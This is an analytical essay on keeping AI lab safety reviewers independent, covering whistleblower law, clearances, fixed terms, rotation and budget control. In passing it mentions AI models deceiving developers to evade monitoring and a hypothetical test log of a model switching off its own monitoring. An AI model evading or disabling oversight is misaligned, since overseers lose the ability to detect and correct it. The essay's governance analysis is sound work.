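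A state-run project would probably also require security clearances. A reviewer whose clearance is withdrawn can be shut out of every job that requires one, whereas dismissal by a private employer ends one job. She might also face prosecution for disclosing classified results, which is a much more serious threat than losing shares. The project would have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Forethought thinks centralisation would probably make models harder to steal, although it would also give thieves more reason to try.

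Clearances would also reduce the supply of outside reviewers. Suppose there are 500 specialists outside the labs and the project hires 200 of them. If a third of the remaining 300 are eligible for a clearance and willing to get one, 100 are left. If half of those hope to work for the project one day, only 50 could judge it without wanting to please a future employer. These numbers are invented, but each step is plausible. Many researchers would fail the citizenship requirements that often come with such work. *How much technical talent is there?* considers IT consulting firms, some of which employ hundreds of thousands, as a source of additional people. Their staff might know how to build AI models, but they would still need practice in finding capabilities that a developer would prefer not to know about.

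A single project could also make a reviewer's job easier. If no Western rival were about to release a similar model, leadership would lose less from a two-month delay and have less reason to pressure her. Forethought accepts that Western companies would race each other less, but thinks racing with China would probably intensify and teams within the project might still compete. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The case against centralisation seems somewhat stronger for safety staff, because a reviewer under less pressure still needs somewhere else to work if her employer ignores her.

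Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a coalition of democracies that includes the United States over a US-only government project. If each member government kept its own experts and gave them access to the models, a reviewer who fell out with the project's leaders might be able to work for one of those governments. Having several governments in charge would help her much less if the project employed all the experts itself.

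### Could safety staff bargain with a sole employer?

Scarce experts have some power of their own. In an article published by Brookings, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that the people who build AI may have more influence over it than their chief executives do. He was writing about labs that compete for staff.

OpenAI's employees showed their collective power in 2023 when they demanded Sam Altman's return, and he was back within days. Many had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Staff with only one possible employer would have no such offer. The employees were opposing the board, so collective action by staff doesn't necessarily strengthen the people who check leadership.

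Workers who can't move to a rival employer can still refuse to work. If they act together, the sole employer faces a sole supplier of labour, which economists call a bilateral monopoly. Suppose each reviewer is worth $500,000 to the project and could earn $200,000 in another field. Both sides would gain from any salary between those figures, and the salary they agree on depends on which side can hold out longer. The reviewers could bargain in the same way for the right to publish.

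Safety reviewers have less bargaining power than engineers because development stops when engineers strike, whereas leadership may be able to release a model sooner when reviewers do. OpenAI's framework already lets the chief executive decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, so a walkout by the group wouldn't block a release. Reviewers would have much more bargaining power if a law or a binding rule required their approval, or if engineers refused to continue without them. The Pacing the Frontier letter shows that lab employees can organise across teams and companies, but signing it was far easier than striking against a sole employer would be.

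Automation could weaken the reviewers further. If AI models can run most safety tests and draft the reports, leadership loses less when a reviewer resigns, and the project can replace a troublesome team with software it controls. The same tools could let ten outside reviewers do the work of a hundred. But those reviewers would need access to capable models, and Forethought expects a single project to give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI than competing companies would.

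## Can safety staff be protected against dismissal and retaliation?

A reviewer who can easily find another job can risk annoying her managers, but others have to rely on the law or their contracts, which by default give them little protection. Most American employment is "at will", meaning that either side can end it at any time without giving a reason. Laws against retaliation, which is harming an employee for raising a concern, are exceptions, and the employee has to show that her case falls within one of them.

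### What a retaliation claim has to prove

The employee must have made a protected disclosure, which means passing on information the law covers to someone the law lists. She also has to show that her employer harmed her, for example by dismissing her, and that the disclosure helped to cause the harm.

The causal link between disclosure and dismissal is usually the hardest part to prove, because the employer holds most of the evidence. American whistleblower laws therefore often split the burden of proof, as does SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The employee must first show that her disclosure was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. Courts don't express this standard as a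 percentage, but it is well above 50%. If a judge thought there was a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway, the company would win under the ordinary civil standard but should lose under this one.

British law, which covers Google DeepMind's London staff, gives less protection because it treats a dismissal as automatically unfair only if the disclosure was the sole or principal reason for it.

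Employers often have several reasons for dismissing someone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. Even when a discrimination complaint is well founded, a court has to guess how the company would have handled the same complaint against a colleague who had raised no objections.

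The timing of a dismissal can help an employee show that it was retaliation. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, ahead of a presentation he was due to give its leadership on the subject (Bloomberg Government, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). California's general whistleblower law presumes that a dismissal within 90 days of a protected disclosure is retaliation, though the employer can rebut this. SB 53's section on catastrophic risks has no such presumption.

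Even a strong claim can take many years. Trevor Murray, an analyst at the bank UBS, had a job rather like a safety reviewer's. He had to certify that his research on mortgage securities reflected his own views, and he told his manager that the trading desk was pressing him to slant it. UBS dismissed him in 2012, saying it was cutting jobs. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud against shareholders, and won a jury verdict in 2017. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he didn't have to prove that UBS had intended to retaliate. In 2025 an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had defined too loosely for the jury what counts as a "contributing factor" in a dismissal.

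An employer can defend itself against a retaliation claim much more easily if the employee breached confidentiality. A reviewer usually needs test logs or internal messages to back up a warning, but her contract probably forbids her to copy or share them. If she does, the company can say it punished her for that breach and not for the warning.

### Whom SB 53 covers

Before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, California protected employees who reported a breach of the law, but not those who reported a danger to the public that broke no law. Many AI risks are of the second kind. SB 53 protects some reports of such dangers when they come from "covered employees", whom California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model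 deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Members of a safety unit are the clearest example of employees covered by California's SB 53, but who else is covered is uncertain. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer who discovered a danger by accident couldn't be sure that the law protected her. Labs often use contractors to test their models, but contractors aren't covered because the California Legislature removed them from the bill.

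The danger also has to be very large. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. That means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident where the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count toward the $1 billion. A reviewer who expected 40 deaths would have no protection under this part of the law, and one who expected hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not either.

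A reviewer may do better to report that a lab broke its own safety commitments, because it is much easier to show that the lab skipped a test it had promised than that its model could kill 50 people. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids them to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Any employee, including those not covered by SB 53's own whistleblower protections, can report a breach of those duties to the authorities under California's older whistleblower law. However, the risk of such reports gives labs a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

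Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 also bans contracts and policies that would stop covered employees from making protected reports. Large developers must offer them an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Anonymity may offer little protection in a small unit, because if only three people ran a test, leadership can probably guess who complained. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

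The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, about what OpenAI received in revenue every 24 seconds in 2025. A lawsuit is a more serious threat because a judge who finds reasonable cause to believe that a lab has broken the law can order it to keep the employee in her job while the case continues. In deciding whether to do so, the judge has to consider whether her dismissal would frighten her colleagues.

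### Federal and European law

There is no equivalent federal law yet. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would cover independent contractors as well as current and former employees. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. The bill has sponsors from both parties, and 22 groups wrote in support of it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported that it was still pending in early November.

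Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to remove a clause that protects reports of a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it. A lab could point to almost any response, such as an extra round of testing, and argue that the employee who reported the danger had no protection. They also note that the bill does nothing for employees on work visas, who could lose the right to stay in the country along with their jobs.

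Congress might also weaken California's SB 53. A draft bill published in June 2026 would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). It is unclear whether this would apply to SB 53's employment rules.

The European Union's protection is stronger on paper. Since 2 August 2026 its 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, which requires companies with the most capable general models to assess and reduce severe risks. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had justified grounds. The directive also covers contractors. American law rarely protects people who go public, but the directive does in some cases, such as when the authorities haven't acted on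 a report or the danger is imminent.

The EU whistleblower directive protects only people who reasonably believe that someone has broken the rules or defeated their purpose, so a general fear about where AI is heading isn't enough. It also works through each member state's national law, and OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work in California. A reviewer in San Francisco could report to the EU's AI Office but would probably struggle to use European law to get her job back.

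### A reviewer shares a log

Suppose a reviewer at a California lab finds a test log showing that a model switched off its own monitoring. She thinks her managers are playing down the incident, so she sends the log to a researcher at a nonprofit that evaluates the lab's models. The lab dismisses her for mishandling confidential information.

She is almost certainly a covered employee, and the log may well give her reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. But SB 53 protects her only if she tells the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, and the nonprofit is none of these. She might have been protected if she had sent the log to a US government body that tests AI models, since the law doesn't define "federal authority", but the UK's AI Security Institute wouldn't qualify.

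Her position is better if she complained to her manager first. That complaint would be a protected disclosure, and she could argue that it contributed to her dismissal even if the lab says it dismissed her for sending the log. The lab would then have to prove, to the higher standard, that it would have dismissed her for sending the log even if she had never complained. This would be much harder if reviewers sent logs to the nonprofit every week and nobody objected. If sending logs was part of her job, the lab would also have to explain what was wrong with sending this one.

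The researcher who received the log has even less protection, because he doesn't work for the lab. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the federal bill to anyone who has access to an unreleased AI system under a written agreement. Their proposal would also bar a lab from using its influence over an evaluator's work to retaliate.

The law therefore favours a reviewer who goes to the attorney general over one who asks an outside expert whether she is right. This is odd, since the expert is more likely to understand the log. The Institute for Law & AI also doubts that the attorney general has a clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

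### What happens to people who report

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower alleged that they were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

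That figure probably overstates the risk of raising a concern. It relies on whistleblowers' own accounts and leaves out everyone whose managers listened and fixed the problem quietly. Many of the cases also date from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which was supposed to protect whistleblowers.

Employees rarely won early cases under the Act. The legal scholar Richard Moberly (2007) examined more than 700 decisions from its first three years and found that employees won 3.6% of Department of Labor investigations and 6.5% of appeals to an administrative judge. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by two senators that the department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress later closed that gap. The win rates don't measure how many employees deserved to win, since some of the other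 claims were presumably weak and some employees settled. But the subsidiary cases show how much protection can depend on a definition, which is a reason to worry about the term "covered employee".

The reviewer in the equity example would lose $1.5 million in unvested shares if dismissed. If she also earns $300,000 a year in cash and spends two years out of work before winning her case, her total loss is $2.1 million. The federal bill would award double back pay, which comes to $4.2 million if the court counts her shares and $1.2 million if it counts only her salary. Gitau and colleagues say the case law on unvested equity is thin and contested. With a 6.5% chance of winning, even the larger award would be worth only $273,000 to her on average. Whistleblowers might win more often under a new law than they did under Sarbanes-Oxley, but she would have to decide whether to speak before anyone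 knew their success rate.

There is better evidence that money affects whether employees report problems. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers from fraud, Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of fraud cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that employees made more complaints about workplace safety after American states raised unemployment benefits, which leave people with more income if they lose their jobs. The federal AI bill offers no rewards, and they would be hard to fund in the same way because a warning that prevents an accident produces no money to share.

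### Protection that comes with the job

Another approach is to protect everyone who holds a particular office, whether or not they have reported anything. A well-known example is the data protection officer, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint. The officer checks how the organisation handles personal data and, like a safety reviewer, usually works for the organisation being checked. Under Article 38(3), the organisation may not instruct the officer on how to carry out the role, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing it. The officer reports directly to top management.

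Under this rule alone, the employer can still claim that it dismissed the officer for something else. German law goes further. A company that has to appoint an officer can end that person's employment only for a reason serious enough to justify instant dismissal, and the protection lasts for a year after the appointment ends. The officer doesn't need to prove why the employer acted.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the German rule in *Leistritz* (2022). Leistritz, a manufacturer, had dismissed its data protection officer, who was also its head of legal affairs, after less than six months, saying it was outsourcing the work. The lower German courts held that a reorganisation wasn't a serious enough reason. The EU court ruled that a country may protect officers even from dismissals unrelated to their work, as long as an employer can still remove an officer who is no longer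 qualified or doesn't do the job properly.

OpenAI has closed several safety teams in reorganisations. A similar rule there would have prevented leadership from using a closure as grounds for dismissing the team's members, though not from closing the team.

*X-FAB Dresden* (2023) concerned a data protection officer who also chaired his company's works council, the body that represents employees. The court confirmed that the German rule was lawful, but added that an officer has a conflict of interest if he also helps decide why and how the company processes personal data. Germany's Federal Labour Court then upheld his removal as officer. By analogy, someone who helps decide which models a lab builds shouldn't also hold the protected post of checking them. Jared Kaplan at Anthropic and Mia Glaese at OpenAI might both have this conflict.

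It is hard to tell how much the GDPR's protection has achieved. European regulators surveyed data protection officers in 2023, received more than 17,000 replies, and found that some officers lacked resources, had conflicting duties or rarely reported to top management. Employers can still ignore an officer they can't easily dismiss. The GDPR's approach also suits a single named officer better than a team of 50. And companies mostly know what the GDPR requires of them, while a safety reviewer often has to judge risks on which experts disagree.

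### Harm short of dismissal

A lab can punish a reviewer without dismissing her, for example by cutting her computing time or no longer inviting her to meetings. The EU directive lists several such measures, including transfers, withheld promotions and bad performance reviews. The American federal bill forbids employers to discriminate "in any other manner", which probably covers most of these measures.

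Retaliation is hard to prove when it takes the form of a transfer or a withheld promotion. Labs reorganise often, so a transfer rarely looks suspicious by itself, and a safety reviewer may never learn that a manager had been planning to promote her. The legal remedies also fit these cases badly. A reviewer who is moved to another team on the same salary has lost no pay, so an award of double back pay gives her nothing. A court could order the lab to return her to her old job, but by then the lab may already have released the model she was worried about.

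Lost access is the most damaging of these for a safety unit, because it also stops the reviewer from finding further problems. A lab could record each reviewer's access to models, test results and meetings, and have a board committee review any cut made within a few months of a warning from that reviewer. The committee could restore the access without proving a motive, unless leadership gave a good reason for the cut.

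### Writing protection into the contract

A lab doesn't have to wait for legislators. It could write three promises into its reviewers' contracts.

One protection is to require a board committee's approval before leadership can dismiss a reviewer. EU law already bars a bank from removing its head of risk without the prior approval of the directors who supervise management. This works only if the directors are independent, which is a concern at OpenAI because its two boards largely overlap. The reviewer should also be able to present her case to the committee, which would probably agree with leadership if it heard only leadership's side.

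The second is that the lab has to give written reasons before the dismissal takes effect. A company that has committed to one explanation can't easily switch to another in court. Written reasons also help an honest employer by limiting rumours. After OpenAI's October dismissals, Jasmine Wang wrote that staff who raised concerns "could be next, without being told why", as KJZZ reported.

The third protection, and probably the most valuable to the reviewer, is continued vesting. If she kept her unvested shares after a dismissal unless an independent arbitrator found serious misconduct, leadership would have much less to threaten her with, and she wouldn't have to win a lawsuit to keep them.

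Bad employees will sometimes use these protections to shield themselves. A reviewer who expects a poor appraisal could file a warning the week before and then call the appraisal retaliation, and the 90-day presumption makes this more tempting. But the presumption only requires the employer to explain its decision, which is easy if the manager recorded the poor performance before the warning arrived. The cost of delay is also small. If a lab had 50 reviewers and the extra procedure kept two incompetent ones in their jobs for six months longer each year, the lab would waste one salary out of 50.

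Suspected leaks are harder to handle because a lab may need to act within hours to protect a model or an unreleased design. It could suspend the suspect's access immediately, keep her on full pay, and give the committee two weeks to decide whether the suspicion was justified. A reviewer who sold secrets to a rival would lose her job and her unvested shares, while one who showed a test log to an approved evaluator would keep both, as long as the lab had clear rules on sharing like those the three dismissed OpenAI researchers asked for.

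## Do fixed terms and rotation keep reviewers independent?

Protection against dismissal doesn't help a reviewer much if her post expires every year and leadership decides whether to renew it. A long fixed term would solve this problem. Rotation guards against a different danger and partly works against long terms, though people often propose the two together as if they were versions of the same thing.

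### Why the two conflict

A reviewer with a fixed term holds her post until a set date. The term protects her from leadership only if it comes with for-cause removal, a rule that allows dismissal only for stated reasons such as misconduct. Without that rule, the term merely limits how long she can serve without being reappointed. Rotation moves her to other work after a set time, however well she has done, so she doesn't grow too close to the people she checks.

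A reviewer with a ten-year term and no rotation is hard to intimidate, but she has ten years to make friends among the developers and adopt their view of the risks. A reviewer who changes posts every year has little time for that, but if leadership chooses her next post, she needs its goodwill every year. Leadership could also use rotation as a pretext for moving an awkward reviewer early.

The possibility of reappointment can undo the independence that a fixed term gives a reviewer. Members of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, served for four years and could serve a second term if the member countries agreed. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, and openly objected to rulings he had helped to write. Colleagues who hoped for another term then knew that their rulings could lose them one.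 The European Court of Human Rights has avoided this problem since 2010 by giving its judges a single nine-year term instead of renewable six-year terms. But with single terms an organisation also loses its best people, and someone near the end of her term has to start thinking about her next employer.

### The Safety Advisory Group's one-year terms

The SAG dates from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that the group's leadership rotated in one-year terms, to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". The chair at the time, Sandhini Agarwal, had worked at OpenAI for five years and had led the group for two months. The framework that OpenAI published that month says the role of chair should rotate. Ordinary members also serve one-year terms, and OpenAI's leadership can reappoint them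 for much the same reasons.

When Caputo criticised the SAG's structure in 2024, he also objected that yearly rotation left the group little room to build institutional memory. Allowing reappointment partly answers this objection, but leadership then decides each year which members to keep, so the group becomes more dependent on leadership as it gains experience. Members who lose their seats presumably keep their ordinary jobs at OpenAI, so the threat is milder than dismissal.

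Caputo proposed protection against removal, board ratification of appointments, and funding that didn't depend on the company's growth. He didn't suggest a length for SAG terms, but his model was the Federal Reserve, whose seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms. One term ends every two years, so a president serving four years can normally count on filling only two seats. In practice, many governors leave early, so presidents fill more.

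He also acknowledged that American courts had been turning against independent agencies since *Seila Law v. CFPB*, a 2020 Supreme Court decision on the president's power to remove officials. That trend shouldn't stop a lab from adopting his proposal, because those rulings concern the president's constitutional powers, and a company is free to limit its own chief executive's powers.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have taken up any of this, and on one point it has moved the other way. Caputo described leadership as appointing the SAG in consultation with the board, but the 2025 framework no longer mentions consultation. The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 may eventually change the SAG, but the changes described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, alignment and security, not the group's membership. OpenAI's *Safety* news page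 listed no new version of the framework between 7 October and 9 November. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal duties, refers readers to the older text for details of how it governs releases. The one-year terms therefore still seem to be in force.

### Nuclear inspectors, bank examiners and auditors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts at least two inspectors full-time at every nuclear plant, with an office on site, according to its *Resident Inspector* page. They see far more than a visitor would, but they also spend years among the staff they inspect, so the commission limits how long they can stay at one plant.

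In September 2025 the commission raised the limit on an inspector's time at a plant from seven years to ten. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) attributes the change to difficulty filling the posts. That difficulty isn't evidence that inspectors can spend ten years at a plant without growing too close to it, and the commission told its staff to assess the effects of the change later.

The commission also has less drastic ways of keeping inspectors detached. It requires each of them to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, "to enhance objectivity" (NRC, 2026). A replacement normally arrives about three months before an inspector leaves, and an overlap of more than six months needs a senior official's approval.

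Bank supervisors also worry about reviewers losing their independence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, rotates the examiners in charge of the largest banks after about five years. For auditors, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the partner who leads a listed company's audit, and the partner who reviews that work, to hand over after five years. Securities and Exchange Commission rules then bar both partners from that client's audit for another five years. The accounting firm can keep the client, so the new partner inherits the files and often much of the team.

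These limits are five to ten times as long as a SAG term, but who controls the appointments probably matters more. The nuclear commission, rather than the plant, decides where its inspectors go next, while OpenAI's leadership decides who stays on the SAG.

### Does rotation change what reviewers do?

Germany's federal government rotates staff as a precaution against corruption. The best-known experiment on rotation, Abbink's *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, tested in a laboratory whether this reduces bribery. One participant played a firm and could offer money to another, who played a public official. The official accepted or refused, and then chose between two options. One gave each player 36 points. The other gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and reduced what other participants earned. An official who had taken a bribe was still free to choose either option, and favouring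 the firm lost him 6 points, so it made sense mainly as a way to get more bribes in later rounds.

In a bribery experiment, Abbink compared pairs who stayed together with pairs he re-matched at random every round. Rotation cut the average bribe by nearly half and harmful decisions by about two thirds.

Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials who met strangers were more likely to accept a bribe and do nothing in return. German participants playing firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. Distrust may not be the whole explanation, though. In an experiment by Špalek (2020), officials had committed to returning the favour, and rotation didn't reduce the proportion of firms that offered bribes. Even so, officials accepted fewer bribes under rotation and made fewer harmful decisions.

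These results fit Tirole's argument that favours depend on long relationships, but they apply only partly to labs. Re-matching gave the official an entirely new partner, whereas a reviewer who rotates between product teams has new colleagues but the same chief executive, who can still remember a favour or a grievance. Abbink's officials also needed no expertise, so his experiment leaves out the main drawback of rotation, which is the loss of expertise when a reviewer is replaced.

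In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) studied real audits in China, where partners have to hand over an audit after five years. They had normally confidential data on the corrections auditors required before a company published its accounts. If two companies draft equally flawed accounts, the one with the stricter auditor will have to make more corrections.

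Corrections were more common in the new partner's first year, possibly because she noticed problems her predecessor had missed. They were also more common in the departing partner's last year, most likely because she didn't want her successor to find something she had let pass. A safety unit could create the same incentive with little effort by having every new reviewer re-examine a few of her predecessor's closed assessments.

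American data offer less support for rotation. Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021) found no evidence that audit quality fell during a partner's five years with a client, and little sign of a benefit when a new partner took over. American auditors may already be careful because they face lawsuits and official inspections. Safety reviewers face much less outside checking, so the Chinese result may be the better guide, although corrections to company accounts are weak evidence for a rule about AI.

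### What a new reviewer has to learn

When a reviewer leaves, some of what she knew is on file. OpenAI's framework commits the company to documenting the reports the SAG receives and the SAG's decisions and reasoning. The files are less likely to record which engineer gives straight answers, or which test once looked reassuring only because someone had set it up wrongly. They may also omit a manager's promise to fix something after the release. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that, even while working there, "I could never really tell what we had promised".

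Some of what a reviewer knows goes out of date even if she stays. Details of how one AI model behaves may be useless within months, whereas a nuclear inspector can still use in her eighth year what she learned in her first, because plants change slowly. But OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so a reviewer who knows their weaknesses can use that knowledge on later models.

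No lab is known to publish how long a reviewer takes to learn its systems, but the pace of releases allows a rough estimate. David Robinson worked on 12 safety reports in three and a half years at OpenAI, or about one every three and a half months. If a newcomer watches her first review, does her second under supervision and leads her third, she would start leading after seven months and finish that review after ten and a half, six weeks before the end of a one-year term.

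Releases now come faster. In the five weeks to 9 November 2026, OpenAI's safety page listed an update to two GPT-6 models, a safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra and the launch of GPT-6 Cyber. A new reviewer may need less time to see three reviews, but her colleagues will have less time to teach her.

One-year terms are probably workable for the SAG because people who already work at the lab need less time to become useful. But these people also know the developers well. An outsider would be more detached but would need most of a year to become useful. A short posting makes more sense for a narrow question. According to thezvi, Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to assess four specific claims about whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company.

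### A schedule for five reviewers

If a unit replaces its members at a steady rate, the share of members still learning equals the learning time divided by the length of the term. With a learning time of ten and a half months, one-year terms would leave 88% of the unit still learning. The share falls to 29% with three-year terms and to about 18% with five-year terms, or roughly one person in a unit of five.

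Five-year terms are therefore a reasonable choice for a unit of five, with one term ending each year and no reappointment. Rotation can then take place within the term:

| Year of service | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Learns from the other four and re-examines some of her predecessor's assessments |
| 2 and 3 | Reviews smaller and specialised models |
| 4 and 5 | Reviews flagship models, and chairs the unit in year 5 |

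Once the schedule is running, there is always one newcomer and two reviewers on each group of models. One member of each pair changes every year, while the other already knows the work. Nobody reviews the same group of models for more than two years, and the longest-serving member becomes chair without leadership choosing her. A new chief executive would have to wait three years to appoint a majority, whereas OpenAI's leadership can replace the entire SAG within a year.

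To stagger the terms, the first five members would need terms of one, two, three, four and five years. They should draw lots for these, because leadership could otherwise give the shortest term to the person it trusts least.

The schedule is harder to apply to specialists. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and few people can judge all of these. If the unit's only biologist leaves, a successor who spends the first year learning can't do her job right away. A three-month overlap like the nuclear inspectors' would help and add only about 5% to the unit's salary costs. Moving a biologist to other models also makes sense only if those models require a biologist's review.

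Resignations would disrupt the timetable too. If 10% of reviewers resigned each year, only 59% would finish a five-year term. Replacements could serve out the rest of the term, as they do at the Federal Reserve. But the Federal Reserve allows them to be reappointed for a full term afterwards, and the same rule would give replacement reviewers a reason to please whoever decides on reappointments.

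Like the nuclear commission, a lab may struggle to fill these posts, since only a few hundred people work full-time on technical AI safety. In that case, lengthening the terms would be better than allowing renewals. A reviewer who stays for seven years may grow somewhat closer to the developers, but one who needs reappointment has to think about leadership's opinion of her from the start.

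## Who should control a safety unit's budget?

A reviewer with a secure five-year term still can't test a model without computers to run it on. Leadership that controls the safety unit's budget can weaken the unit without dismissing or moving anyone.

### What the budget pays for

Salaries are the most visible part of a safety unit's budget. Headcount also matters, because a hiring freeze leaves the same reviewers to cover more models each year. The unit also needs compute and early access to each model, ideally including a version without safeguards, which shows what the model could do if someone got around them.

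Suppose a full set of tests takes 10,000 chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip running for a day. A unit with 500 chips can finish in 20 days. If leadership cuts it to 200 chips and the release is 20 days away, it can run only 40% of the tests. If the final version of the model also arrives just a week before release, it can run only 14%. The reviewers still get their full salaries, and they can honestly report that they found no sign of danger when a test they had no time to run would have found one.

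This kind of shortage is hard to distinguish from ordinary scarcity, since most teams at a lab want more chips. A guaranteed share of compute helps only if everyone knows what total it is a share of, and one problem with OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team was that this was unclear. A lab could guarantee reviewers compute equal to, say, 1% of what it used to train the model under review, so their allowance would grow as training used more compute. The guarantee would also have to bar product teams from borrowing the reviewers' chips in a busy week.

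### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on how control of a checker's pay affects the checking comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of its most polluting plants have needed a yearly environmental audit. Originally, each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney smoke, and reported to the state regulator, which could close a plant that broke the limits.

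The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. This rotation did little to make auditors independent, because the next client would also be a plant looking for a lenient auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

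Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four parts:

- **Assignment:** the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- **Central payment:** auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
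- **Rechecks:** engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked some of these plants without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of them as meeting the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the rechecks were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. A similar cluster of AI risk assessments just below a danger threshold would be suspicious, although a lab produces so few assessments that the pattern might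 take years to appear.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from better firms joining the experiment.

Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters, so the proportion of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator used its harshest measures, such as cutting off electricity, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore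 seem to have changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

### Why payment can't take all the credit

Harvard Business School's summary for managers, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, attributes the result to who selected and paid the auditor. The experiment can't establish this, because the researchers introduced assignment, central payment and rechecks together. Falsely favourable reports fell from about 29% of readings to 5%, so they were more than five times as likely under the old system, not 80% more likely as the summary states.

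The parts of the reform probably depended on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still invented the readings. If plants had kept choosing their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have won auditors work, whoever paid them. And an auditor paid too little to take measurements couldn't have reported them accurately, however often the colleges checked.

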